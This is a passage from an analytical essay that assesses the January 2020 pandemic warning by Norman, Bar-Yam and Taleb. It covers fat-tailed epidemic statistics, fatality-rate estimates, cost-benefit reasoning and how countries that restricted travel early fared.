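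However, Wong and Collins had pooled two diseases. Fifteen of their events came from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus. These included the two largest events, one of which was 187 infections in a Hong Kong apartment building. Daouia and colleagues separated the diseases and found a much thinner tail for the new virus, with an exponent of about 4. They got nearly the same exponent from contact tracing in two Indian states, where 62,540 of 88,527 cases had infected nobody the tracers could find and the most infections traced to one person was 39. In South Korean data from early 2020, they could not rule out a tail that was not fat at all.

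An exponent of 4 weakens the note's point about measurement. In their July 2020 paper on forecasting, Taleb and colleagues suggested treating a variable as unforecastable in practice if its exponent is 2.5 or less. By that rule of thumb, a few thousand traced cases would give a useful average for the number of people each case infects, but nobody had that many on 26 January.

The inequality matters for policy even with the thinner tail. Wong and Collins simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people, a few of whom had very many contacts, and found that isolating everyone with more than ten contacts brought R0 below 1. The same rule failed when contacts were spread more evenly. This result supports limits on large gatherings, which the January note never specifically mentions. By July, Taleb and colleagues had put superspreader events first among the things to reduce.

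### Spread without symptoms

Norman and colleagues raised silent spread as an unknown, whereas Ferguson expected it. Once his team had established that Wuhan was detecting only a small fraction of its infections, he reasoned that many of the rest must be mild or symptomless and that these people would be somewhat infectious. On 4 February SAGE, the committee of scientists advising the British government, concluded that people with mild symptoms were likely to transmit the virus and that it could not rule out transmission by people with no symptoms.

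A review of studies published that November put the share of infections without symptoms at 35%, though results varied widely. Ferguson's team later estimated that people who never developed symptoms were about one-seventh as infectious as people with symptoms, and those who had yet to develop them two-thirds as infectious. Most of the danger from people without symptoms therefore came from those about to fall ill. The ECDC's reassurance about Europe had depended on such people not spreading the virus.

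### How deadly it was

About 3% of people with confirmed infections had died by late January. Norman and colleagues considered that the delay before deaths made this figure too low, but not that missed infections made it too high.

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb were right that early fatality rates were too low because deaths lag behind confirmed cases. The share of China's confirmed cases who had died rose from 2.3% on 11 February to 5.5% by 21 July, when few patients were still ill. But converting that case fatality rate into an infection fatality rate requires an estimate of how many infections went unconfirmed.

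The evacuation of foreigners from Wuhan provided an unplanned survey of how many people were infected. Between 29 January and 8 February, health workers tested everybody on twelve flights out of the city, whether or not they felt ill. From the results, Ferguson's team estimated that about 1% of people in Wuhan were infected at the epidemic's peak. If an infected person tests positive for 14 days, as the team assumed, the official count included only one infection in 19 (range one in 10 to one in 35). The team's fatality rate for confirmed cases, after allowing for deaths still to come, was 18%, far above the crude 3%. Adjusting for the missed infections gave an infection fatality rate of 0.8–0.9% on 10 February, less than a third of the crude figure, and the team revised it to 0.7% by early March.

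For Britain, whose population is older than China's, the team predicted that 0.9% of infected people would die. Later studies of the first wave there, which used antibody surveys to count past infections, found rates from 0.9%, excluding care home deaths, to 1.57%. The crude January figure was two to three times too high as an estimate of an infected person's risk of death, and a minister who followed the note's advice on mortality would have raised it further.

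Even with the error corrected, the threat was serious. Ferguson calculated that if 80% of the British population caught the virus, a fatality rate of 0.9–1% would mean about 500,000 deaths. A 3% rate would have meant around 1.5 million deaths, and a 0.1% rate, which would have made milder measures more defensible, 50,000. The missed infections meant that the virus was less deadly than it looked but also harder to stop, because undetected patients could not be isolated.

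Bar-Yam's institute later argued for a much higher fatality rate. Shen, Van Gennep and Bar-Yam (2020), in *The IFR of the Diamond Princess has been misreported*, looked at a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, where 14 of 696 infected people had died, or 2.0%. They disputed the 0.65% then used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which came from a review of 24 estimates. One of these, 0.6%, was extrapolated from the ship to China based on the first seven deaths aboard. Deaths had since doubled, so their complaint about outdated data was fair. The later deaths are another example of the delay that the January note had warned about.

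The ship's 2.0% death rate is nonetheless a poor guide to the general population. It could be too high, because people aged 80 or over made up 8.7% of those infected on the ship, against 3% of the patients in the Chinese study used for comparison. Ferguson distrusted it because it may be too low, since the passengers were well-off, healthy enough for a cruise and treated in good hospitals. With only 14 deaths, chance leaves a range of roughly 1% to 3%. Shen and colleagues themselves called the figure suspect because the statistics were so poor. Using it instead of the 0.6% in a plain average of 24 estimates would have raised the average by about 0.06 percentage points.

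### Did deadlier strains take over?

The note warns of the "selective dominance of increasingly worse pathogens", and for two years the coronavirus seemed to fit this pattern. Ferguson attributes part of the rise in Britain's infection fatality rate in the winter of 2020 to the greater severity of the Alpha variant, which spread there that December. WHO describes Delta, which followed in 2021, as more lethal too, and counts it among the causes of that year's peak in deaths.

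Then Omicron displaced Delta at the end of 2021. It spread faster still: Daouia and colleagues cite a study that found its effective reproduction number in Denmark was more than three times Delta's. But it was milder than Delta, even after accounting for existing immunity. All three variants fit the claim if "worse" means only faster-spreading, but Omicron does not if it means deadlier, as an argument about extinction requires.

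Natural selection favours whatever helps a virus spread. People with Covid-19 pass it on mainly in the days around their first symptoms, and those who die usually do so weeks later, so killing the host does little to reduce a strain's spread and nothing to increase it. Lethality can then rise or fall as a side effect of other changes. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo seem to have accepted this by July 2020, when they wrote that diseases mutate towards more or less lethality. Three variants of one virus show no steady trend towards deadlier strains, though they are a weak test of a claim about all pathogens over the long run.

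### Does uncertainty always make things worse?

For early growth, the arithmetic supports the note's claim that "practically all the uncertainty" makes things worse. Infections that grow at a steady rate of 0.2 a day multiply by e^(0.2 × 30), or about 400, in 30 days. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average rate is still 0.2, but infections multiply by 20 at the slower rate and 8,100 at the faster one. The average of those is about 4,060, so uncertainty about the growth rate makes the expected outbreak ten times larger.

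Taleb and colleagues worked through an extreme case in which the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The chance that r exceeds s is e^(−λs), where 1/λ is the average rate. After t days, infections have multiplied by X = e^(rt). X exceeds x when r exceeds (ln x)/t, which has probability x^(−λ/t). This is a power law with a tail exponent of λ/t, which shrinks every day. If the average growth rate is 0.1 a day, λ is 10, and the expected number of infections is infinite from the tenth day on. Taleb calls it a paradox that a thin-tailed growth rate can produce such a fat-tailed distribution of deaths. The infinite expectation is an artefact of the model, which sets no limit on the growth rate or on the number of people who can be infected.

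The fatality rate behaves differently. Deaths equal infections multiplied by the infection fatality rate, so doubling the rate doubles the deaths. Uncertainty about the rate means the toll could be higher or lower, but it doesn't change the expected toll. If 10 million people are infected and the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, deaths will be 50,000 or 150,000. The average is 100,000, the same as with a known rate of 1%.

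Uncertainty about R0 can even lower the expected toll over a long enough period. In the standard model of an unchecked epidemic, the share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). With WHO's January range, this gives 51% at an R0 of 1.4 and 89% at 2.5, an average of 70%. At the midpoint of 1.95, it gives 78%. The average is lower because a fast epidemic runs out of people to infect, so raising R0 from 1.95 to 2.5 adds only 11 percentage points, while lowering it to 1.4 removes 27.

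Norman and colleagues could answer that they were writing about the first weeks, when growth is still exponential and intervention is cheapest, and for that period they are right. They could add that the fatality rate depends partly on growth. Ferguson warned that if the epidemic overwhelmed hospitals, the rate could climb from about 1% towards the share of infected people who needed a bed, which his team put at 4.4%. A fast epidemic would then be deadlier per infection as well as larger. Still, "practically all" is an overstatement, because the uncertainty about missed infections, one of the biggest that January, meant the danger could be either greater or smaller than it appeared.

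### How fat is the tail?

Norman and colleagues called the outbreak an extreme fat-tailed process without offering data on past epidemics. In April 2020 Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo supplied some in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. The paper lists 72 epidemics that each killed at least about 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, then at about 133,500 deaths. The three largest, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu, account for nearly three-quarters of all the deaths.

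They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a distribution's tail from its largest values. Because no epidemic can kill more people than exist, they first rescaled the death tolls so that the upper limit, the world's population of 7.7 billion, became infinite. This barely changes the historical figures, which are all far below that limit. They then fitted a curve to the deadliest third of the epidemics, those with more than about 200,000 deaths, and converted the results back to the original scale.

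Cirillo and Taleb estimated the tail exponent at about 0.62, which means that far out in the tail, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. An exponent below 1 also means that without the ceiling there would be no finite average, so however long the record, another huge epidemic could still pull the average up. With the ceiling, they estimated an expected toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The exponent stayed below 1 when they varied every death toll at random by up to 20%, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. But the margin of error was wide, and they conceded in a footnote that more data might lead to a finite average.

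Cirillo and Taleb concluded that pandemics pose a potentially existential risk. Taken literally, their fitted curve implies that about one in 800 epidemics with over 200,000 deaths would kill 99% of humanity. No epidemic in their data came close to that. The Black Death, the largest on the list, killed the equivalent of less than 2% of today's population, and the curve beyond that point depends on how Cirillo and Taleb chose to rescale the numbers near the upper limit. The curve also takes no account of biology, so it cannot show that such a disease is possible.

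In a larger study, *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found a similar exponent of 0.71. They examined 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population), whereas Cirillo and Taleb had used total deaths.

The results from Marani and colleagues fit less well with the note's claim that the tail is "becoming fatter as connectivity increases". A single curve described the intensity of epidemics over the whole period, while the number of epidemics a year varied ninefold. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu could be expected once every 91 years at the time and once every 400 years now, though they warned that new diseases emerging from animals could shorten this to 127 years. But the data they fitted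 end before mass air travel, and they assumed that the shape of the curve has not changed since. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reject past intervals between pandemics as a guide because connectivity has increased, but their evidence is the 2006 predator-prey simulation.

The sharpest criticism came from the physicist Álvaro Corral, whose *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fitted them just as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Such a distribution can be extremely unequal, but its average is finite, and statisticians who reserve "fat-tailed" for power laws do not count it as fat-tailed. Artificial data that Corral generated from a log-normal curve passed every test that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as a sign of a power law. Corral's estimate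 of the power-law exponent also rose with the minimum death toll, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 at the highest thresholds, as it would for log-normal data.

Corral also objected to the list of epidemics. It has only one between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but eleven since 2008, and it omits at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb dropped entries at random, but this cannot correct for epidemics missing from the list. Corral argued that the historical record does not establish a power law, though he thought one reasonable on theoretical grounds. Societies tend to push a large epidemic's reproduction number down to about 1, and simple models produce a power law when that number is exactly 1.

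The list also includes only epidemics that had already become large, a limitation that matters more for a decision in January 2020. SARS and MERS, the two earlier coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks, are missing because each killed fewer than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues answered a charge of selection bias by saying that their subject was pandemics and that little can be learned about the tail from small outbreaks. That is a good answer for the shape of the tail. But the new virus had killed 56 people by 26 January, and a minister needed to know how likely it was to grow large enough to join the list, which can't be worked out from the list itself.

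Corral also worked out what each approach implied for Covid-19, which had killed about a million people when he wrote. Past epidemics that reached a million deaths went on to kill 21 million on average. The log-normal curve gave an expected death toll of about 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gave an infinite one. WHO's figure of 22.1 million excess deaths is closest to the historical average, but one outcome is not enough to choose between the curves.

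## Would ordinary cost-benefit analysis have given the same advice in January 2020?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could have justified cutting travel from China in January 2020, even for a government that did not fear human extinction. With even a modest chance of a very deadly pandemic, the expected number of lives saved by acting early could have outweighed the measure's low cost. The same analysis would not have justified shutting down a whole country that month, unless the government was ready to reopen it within weeks if the threat faded.

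### What epidemiologists had already estimated

Norman and colleagues distrusted early estimates, but some careful ones existed by the time they wrote. For example, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues at Imperial College had inferred from three cases abroad that Wuhan had about 1,700 cases (*Case estimates of COVID-19*, 2020).

The team's third report, *Transmissibility of 2019-nCoV* (2020), came out the day before the note. Imai, Cori and colleagues simulated thousands of possible epidemics to find the values of R0 at which about 4,000 people in Wuhan would have fallen ill by 18 January. They judged 2.6 the most likely, with a range of 1.5 to 3.5, so control measures had to block over 60% of transmission.

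These simulations already allowed for superspreaders. The main criticism of R0 in the note was that early data missed them. The Imperial team assumed that infectiousness varied from person to person as much as it had in SARS. When they assumed much less variation, their central estimate of R0 fell only from 2.6 to 2.5, and the range narrowed to 1.6 to 2.9. They acknowledged that nobody yet had a reliable fatality rate. To control the spread, they relied on finding and isolating patients, including those with mild illness, and did not recommend travel limits.

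Leung and Wu (2020), at the University of Hong Kong, came much closer to the note's advice. On 27 January, the day after the note, their *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak* estimated that about 44,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January, when WHO had counted 1,320 cases worldwide. They warned that a global epidemic might be about to begin, and they wanted "substantial, draconian measures limiting population mobility" immediately, along with cancelled mass gatherings, closed schools and working from home. They based this advice on an estimate of how one virus was spreading, without any premise about ruin, but they did not weigh the costs either.

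Four days later the team published a fuller analysis in *The Lancet*, *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV* (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020). The team raised its estimate for Wuhan to about 76,000 infections, with an R0 of 2.68 and a doubling time of 6.4 days. They now wrote that governments should seriously consider draconian limits in affected areas, and that other places should have plans ready.

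In their model, cutting contact did far more than cutting travel. Halving travel between Chinese cities made a negligible difference, and so did sealing off Wuhan, because dozens of infections had already reached several other big cities. Reducing transmission everywhere by 25% delayed the peak by about a month and halved its height. A 50% reduction left the epidemic growing slowly through the first half of the year, and a reduction of more than 63% ended it.

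British planners also had a death toll to use. On 27 January SPI-M-O (2020), the British government's epidemic modelling group, decided that there was too little evidence to set a worst case for this virus and adopted the existing one for pandemic flu. In that scenario half the population falls ill and 2.5% of the sick die, which comes to more than 800,000 deaths in Britain. But officials that week still had no probability for the scenario, which they would have needed for a cost-benefit analysis.

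### What forecasters expected

One place to look for a probability was Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), which was open from 19 January to 10 February, asked how many people would catch the virus before 2021. The highest possible answer was "more than 100,000", and forecasters gave it about 79% when the question closed. That was low, given that the Hong Kong team thought Wuhan alone had come close to 100,000 infections in January. A replacement question, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), opened on 27 January with a ceiling of a billion. When it closed in late March, the median forecast was 331 million, but most governments had already made their decisions.

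The best-known wrong forecast came from the superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate. On 20 February they gave a 3% chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later, and two weeks after that they saw no reason to change it, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. By 13 March they had raised it only to 13%, as Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reported. The count passed 200,000 within a week. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), which put the same question to the public, closed on 19 March with more than 200,000 as the answer.

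The reasoning behind the 3% forecast was better than the forecast itself. China's count was growing slowly by 20 February, so the total could pass 200,000 only if the roughly 1,000 confirmed cases elsewhere multiplied more than a hundredfold in a month. At the Hong Kong team's doubling time, they would have reached about 23,000. The virus was spreading faster than that, and testing was also catching up with unnoticed infections. The forecast was only about confirmed cases by a fixed date, so a minister who took 3% as the chance of an eventual pandemic would have misread it.

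Others relied on precedent. The Science Media Centre, a London press office that collects scientists' comments, quoted one expert as saying that SARS and MERS had shown Britain could manage such threats. But two successes are too few to show that the chance of failure was close to zero. A standard rule of thumb, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely beforehand, puts the chance of failure the next time at one in four.

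### Working out the decision

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the loss a measure is expected to prevent with what the measure costs. Under this test, a government should act if p × L × s is greater than C, where p is the probability of disaster, L is the loss if disaster comes, s is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure.

Suppose a minister gives the outbreak a 5% chance of killing 20 million people worldwide, roughly what would happen if half the world caught a disease that killed one infected person in 200. The expected toll is a million deaths. A measure that averts 10% of them saves 100,000 lives on average, and one that averts 1% saves 10,000. The table shows the expected number of lives saved for other values:

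| Chance of 20 million deaths | 1% averted | 10% averted | 50% averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |

To compare lives saved with the cost of a measure, the minister has to put a dollar value on a life. At $1 million each, a tenth of what American agencies use, saving 100,000 lives (10% of the deaths) would justify spending $100 billion, and saving 10,000 (1%) would justify only $10 billion. Tourists spent about $1.5 trillion abroad in 2019, so halving international tourism for a month would have cost about $60 billion. That would have been worth doing if it averted 10% of the deaths, but not if it averted 1%.

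Probability and effectiveness count equally in the formula, since doubling either one doubles the lives saved. Effectiveness mattered more in January because people knew much less about it. Informed guesses at the probability might have ranged from 5% to 50%, a factor of ten. Guesses at the share of deaths averted could range from almost none to almost all, and could even be negative. When Ferguson's team presented strong measures to SAGE in late February, Whitty worried that postponing the epidemic to the winter might make it worse, because hospitals are busiest then.

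Ferguson expected little from border controls. In early February he told Whitty that if Britain and the European Union together stopped all travel to and from China, they might delay the epidemic by three weeks. Both men thought Britain acting alone would gain only a minor delay. A three-week delay by itself prevents almost none of the deaths, but it prevents more if a government uses the time to build up testing or learn how to treat patients.

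Superspreading, which Norman and colleagues brought up for a different reason, makes travel limits more promising. Under the Imperial team's main assumptions, an R0 of 2.6 and a dispersion parameter of 0.16, most infected people infect nobody, and a chain of cases started by one infected traveller has about a 79% chance of dying out by itself. Twenty infected travellers have a 99% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, but two have only a 38% chance. If everybody were equally infectious, two would also have a 99% chance. So a government that kept out nine in ten infected travellers had a fair chance of avoiding a lasting outbreak for a while, but not indefinitely if infected travellers kept arriving.

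A cost-benefit analysis can only compare the options that somebody has thought to include. Ferguson recalled no discussion before 2020, in Britain or the United States, of suppressing an epidemic for many months in a country where it had already spread. SAGE first discussed school closures and similar measures for Britain on 13 February, and then only as a way to delay the peak. Until the third week of February, Ferguson doubted that China's restrictions could bring the reproduction number below one. A British analysis in January would therefore probably have left out the most effective policy. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb were right that the leverage of well-chosen extraordinary measures "can be very high", though they gave no evidence for it.

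The formula also leaves out the fact that a government can reverse travel restrictions but not the spread of a virus. If it restricts travel for three weeks and the outbreak dies down, it has lost three weeks of travel. If it waits three weeks for better data and the outbreak is real, infections have grown about tenfold at the Hong Kong team's rate. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it is an ordinary cost-benefit reason to act early, as the note instructs.

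### The cost-benefit studies of March 2020

American economists did publish such calculations in March 2020, after the pandemic had reached the United States. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam of the University of Chicago used the Imperial team's projections to estimate that three to four months of moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by October. Even after valuing older people's lives at less than younger people's, they put the benefit at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household, but they did not estimate the cost of distancing.

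Linda Thunström and colleagues at the University of Wyoming estimated both the benefits and the costs of social distancing. In their main case, distancing saved 1.24 million lives, worth $12.4 trillion at $10 million each, and cost an extra $7.2 trillion in lost output, for a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. Both studies found that distancing was worth a great deal without relying on a premise about ruin.

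The margin disappears at the value per life implied by Greenstone and Nigam's $8 trillion, which is about $4.7 million. At that value, the lives in the Wyoming study would be worth $5.8 trillion, less than the cost of saving them. The answer therefore depended on how much less, if at all, a government should spend to save a person of 80 than a person of 30. Taleb and colleagues rejected such pricing altogether, asking readers at what price they would kill their parents or grandparents.

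They also objected to blaming the whole economic loss on government measures, because frightened customers avoid restaurants even when the law allows them to go. They pointed to Sweden, where restaurant attendance fell sharply without a lockdown. This is a fair criticism of any study that compares a shutdown with business as usual, but it applies to the benefits as well as the costs, since people who stay home voluntarily also prevent some of the deaths that the study credits to the policy.

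Both studies assumed there would be an epidemic, but nobody could be sure of that in January. On the Wyoming figures, months of national distancing would cost $7.2 trillion and bring $12.4 trillion in benefits if there were an epidemic, so they would be worth the cost only if the chance of an epidemic were above 58%. At 5%, the expected benefit would be $620 billion. Ordinary analysis in January would therefore have favoured cheap, temporary limits and rejected a long shutdown. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb give no way to distinguish between the two, because they ask governments to prune contact networks "drastically" and leave out cost.

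### Belief without action

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that the main failure of early 2020 was poor decision-making. He conceded that the pandemic had been very hard to predict. The superforecasters had missed it, and American share prices were at a record high in mid-February. But he thought anyone who put the chance of a pandemic at 10 or 20 percent should still have wanted tough measures. He said journalists had told readers that a disaster was unlikely without asking their experts for a probability.

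Alexander cited an old survey of an online forum where people discuss probability. Active members, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while people with no interest in the procedure gave it 15%. The two groups gave similar odds but differed over what a small chance was worth. He thought health officials had made a related mistake about face masks by assuming that a measure without strong trials did not work.

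He concluded that quarantine and distancing were worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20 percent chance of averting catastrophe. That figure combines two numbers in the formula, the chance of a pandemic and the chance that the measures would stop it. If the first is 20 percent and the second is 10 percent, the measures have only a 2 percent chance of averting catastrophe. So his argument assumes that the measures work, which was the least certain thing in January. He also praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for warning about both Ebola in 2014 and the coronavirus. Ebola reached about 30,000 cases, not the million she had feared, so praising both warnings makes sense only if false alarms do little harm.

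Alexander's diagnosis does fit what some people later wrote about themselves. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalled telling a friend on 4 February that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By late February he had accepted that millions might die, but he took a few more weeks to respond as though it were true. One of his readers described reasoning in March that everybody in the United States would catch the virus and 1% would die, which makes about 3 million deaths. Because that sounded crazy, the reader posted a forecast of 30,000. A fixed rule may help people like this more than a calculation would, since they had done the calculation and disregarded the answer.

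The note by Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb had the opposite problem, since it called for action without any calculation. A commenter on the blog Windows on Theory called it "curiously almost detail free" and found Imperial's reports from the same days much more informative. The complaint is accurate, because a minister could learn from Imperial that measures had to stop over 60% of transmission, and the note gave no comparable figure. But the Imperial reports did not tell a minister whether to restrict travel or close schools, while the note did take a position on travel.

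### The dispute with John Ioannidis

The sharpest argument over acting without data began on 17 March 2020, when the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in an article on the health news site STAT that governments were making enormous decisions without knowing how many people had the virus. He called for testing random samples of the population. He accepted that short lockdowns might be bearable, but asked how anyone could tell whether long ones did more good than harm.

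To show how uncertain things were, John Ioannidis supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and 0.3% of those would die. This would mean about 10,000 deaths, too few to stand out among the deaths from flu-like illness in a normal year. He also mentioned a scenario with 40 million deaths worldwide, but did not endorse it. The United States passed 10,000 deaths within three weeks and had about 350,000 by the end of 2020. The specialists whom McAndrew and Reich (2020) surveyed in March and April came closer. They expected 150,000 to 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year and thought nearly a million plausible.

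Most of the error in Ioannidis's estimate of 10,000 deaths came from the share of people he assumed would be infected. His fatality rate of 0.3% was perhaps a third of the true figure, but he assumed that 1% of the population would be infected, when an unchecked epidemic would have reached around 80%. With 80% infected, his own fatality rate gives about 790,000 deaths. He also overstated how little anybody knew. Four days before his article, Ferguson's team had posted an infection fatality rate estimated partly from the Wuhan evacuation flights.

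In June the *International Journal of Forecasting* arranged an exchange between the two sides. Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that models' predictions had been badly wrong, including those of how many hospital beds the United States would need. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, and recommended forecasting a full range of outcomes instead of a single number.

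Taleb (2020) replied that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because a single number means little when a quantity is so fat-tailed. He thought no more evidence was needed, since the history of pandemics already showed how bad they could become, and he argued that it was cheapest to stop one at the start. He wrote that a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane without waiting for proof. He held that any source of uncertainty "should make us follow the most paranoid route".

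The longer reply that Taleb wrote with Bar-Yam and Cirillo was more careful. They wrote that serious uncertainty justifies the paranoid route only "under some conditions", and acknowledged that some claims of risk are frivolous. They accused Ioannidis of the "delay fallacy", the idea that people should delay a decision because they will know more later. Another Ioannidis paper had compared the daily risk to people under 65 in many badly hit places with the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles. They attacked this comparison because car crashes are not contagious.

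Taleb and colleagues had a deeper objection to expected values, which was that when death tolls have a tail as fat as the one Cirillo and Taleb had estimated, the average depends on extremes that nobody has observed. The 20 million deaths in the example above stand for a range of possible tolls. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance that the disease kills all 7.7 billion people raises the expected toll from 1 million to nearly 1.8 million. A minister could not have determined from any data whether that chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

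This objection is much stronger against a decision to do nothing. If a measure is worth its cost when the minister counts only the 20 million, worse outcomes strengthen the case, so the minister does not need to estimate them. If the measure is not worth its cost on that count, including the extremes could reverse the answer. They could also reverse a decision to act if the measure itself might have disastrous effects. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner wrote that anybody who considers extreme values for the disease should also consider them for the harms of lockdown.

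Taleb and colleagues also made a cost-benefit argument, the kind of reasoning that the January note had ruled out. They wrote that the note's proposals were meant to reduce the economic damage, and that prevention is "orders of magnitude cheaper than the cure". This is their most persuasive argument, and it would convince someone who had never heard of non-ergodic risks.

Andrew Gelman, who reviewed the exchange that June, sided mostly with Taleb on forecasting. He wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". But he titled his discussion "(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed", adding "(Some)" to Ioannidis's title. Taleb and colleagues thought even Gelman was too hopeful, because a forecast built from past observations will miss extremes that have not happened yet.

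Ioannidis was right that governments lacked basic data, that random testing would supply it and that long restrictions needed separate justification. He was wrong to illustrate the danger with a number that assumed the epidemic would stay small. Taleb rightly argued that delay was harmful and that a lack of data was no reason to feel safe, but he went too far in dismissing new evidence. Governments could not learn from the history of pandemics whether border checks would miss most infected travellers or whether China's restrictions were working, and both facts were directly relevant to what they should do.

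### A default for when nobody has the numbers

The ruin argument did add something that an expected-value calculation lacks, a rule for what to do before people agree on the inputs. In Britain, that agreement took weeks. Ferguson's team published an estimate of the infection fatality rate on 10 February, but some members of the advisory committees questioned it and did not want to depend on a single group. SAGE therefore did not accept 1% as a planning figure until late February, and signed it off in early March. Infections that double every 6.4 days grow about twentyfold in four weeks. Ferguson also suspected that calling the figure part of a "reasonable worst case" had led officials to expect something milder.

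Taleb and colleagues would have shifted the burden of proof. They wrote that people should require "evidence of no harm" instead of "evidence of harm" where survival is at stake. Under that standard, the committees' doubts about the fatality rate would have been a reason to restrict travel and contact while the debate continued.

A government could adopt such a default without accepting the ruin argument. Between outbreaks, it could estimate the costs and benefits of responding to new respiratory viruses in general, then commit in advance to restricting arrivals for three weeks whenever one is spreading between people in several countries and nobody knows how deadly it is. This rule would be as quick to apply as the note's, and it would also set how much to restrict and when to review the decision. To design it, the government would have had to count the costs of applying it to outbreaks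 that turned out to be minor.

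## Did places that restricted travel and contact early do better?

Governments tried many versions of the note's advice in 2020, though never under controlled conditions. Places that limited arrivals early and also isolated infected people had very few deaths that year. Italy and the United States cut travel from China but then did little else for weeks, and fared about as badly as Britain, which imposed no such ban.

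### Seven places that acted early on China

All seven places in this table restricted arrivals from China within two weeks of the note. Their domestic measures differed far more than their travel restrictions did.

| Place | Limits on arrivals from China | Limits on contact at home | Covid-19 deaths by end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Health checks on flights from Wuhan, 31 December; ban on all mainland residents, 6 February | Quarantine, contact tracing and masks, but no lockdown | 7 | 0.3 |
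| Vietnam | End of Wuhan flights, 24 January; end of all mainland flights, 1 February | Cordon around a commune of 10,000 people, 13 February; national distancing in April | 35 | 0.4 |
| Mongolia | Closure of road crossings, late January; ban on arrivals from China, 1 February | School closures from 27 January | Under 5 | About 1 |
| New Zealand | Ban on foreigners from China, 3 February | National lockdown, 25 March | 25 | 5 |
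| Australia | Ban on foreigners from China, 1 February | National distancing from late March; long lockdown in Melbourne from July | 909 | 35 |
| Italy | Ban on flights from China, 31 January | Cordon around 11 towns, 23 February; national lockdown, 10 March | About 74,000 | 1,240 |
| United States | Ban on most foreigners from China, 2 February | State stay-at-home orders from 19 March | About 350,000 | 1,060 |

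Counts of confirmed deaths miss people who were never tested, but deaths from all causes show the same gap. New Zealand registered about 5% fewer deaths in 2020 than in 2019, partly because its restrictions also suppressed flu, and Taiwan's total fell too. Italy had about 100,000 more deaths than its average for 2015 to 2019, and the United States had about 529,000 more than in 2019. Both increases amount to roughly 1,600 to 1,700 deaths per million people. Vietnam and Mongolia have no equally reliable figures.

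The Italian and American bans had large gaps. Italy stopped direct flights, but travellers from China could still arrive through other airports. The American order exempted citizens, permanent residents and many of their relatives, and did not cover Europe until 13 March, by which time European travellers had brought the virus to New York. Neither country was testing widely enough to detect the infections it had let in. Italy found its first locally infected patient on 20 February, in the Lombard town of Codogno, after the virus had spread undetected for weeks.

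### What else set the successful places apart

Taiwan, New Zealand and Australia are islands, which makes their borders easier to close. But Mongolia and Vietnam have long land borders with China, and Britain did badly despite being an island. Taiwan and Vietnam had learned from fighting SARS in 2003 how dangerous a coronavirus could be, but New Zealand and Australia had almost no experience of it. Vietnam and Mongolia also have young populations, which lowers the number of deaths but can't explain why Vietnam had confirmed only about 1,500 infections by the end of 2020.

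Luck is harder to rule out as an explanation. New Zealand is remote, did not confirm a case until 28 February, and was then in late summer. Taiwan did not have these advantages. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used airline data and the spread of infection in Chinese cities to estimate where infected travellers would go. It estimated that before Wuhan closed, 9.5% of infected travellers leaving mainland China were bound for Taiwan and 4.7% for the United States, which made Taiwan's exposure per resident about 28 times as high.

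The table also leaves out countries that do not fit the pattern. Peru closed its borders and locked down early, on 16 March, with fewer than 100 confirmed cases, but still went on to have one of the highest death rates in the world. Many Peruvians had to go out each day to earn money and buy food in crowded markets. South Korea kept deaths low without a national lockdown or a broad ban on travel from China. It barred only travellers from Hubei, in early February, and stopped a large outbreak in the city of Daegu with mass testing and tracing. By the end of the year it had about 900 deaths in a population of 52 million.

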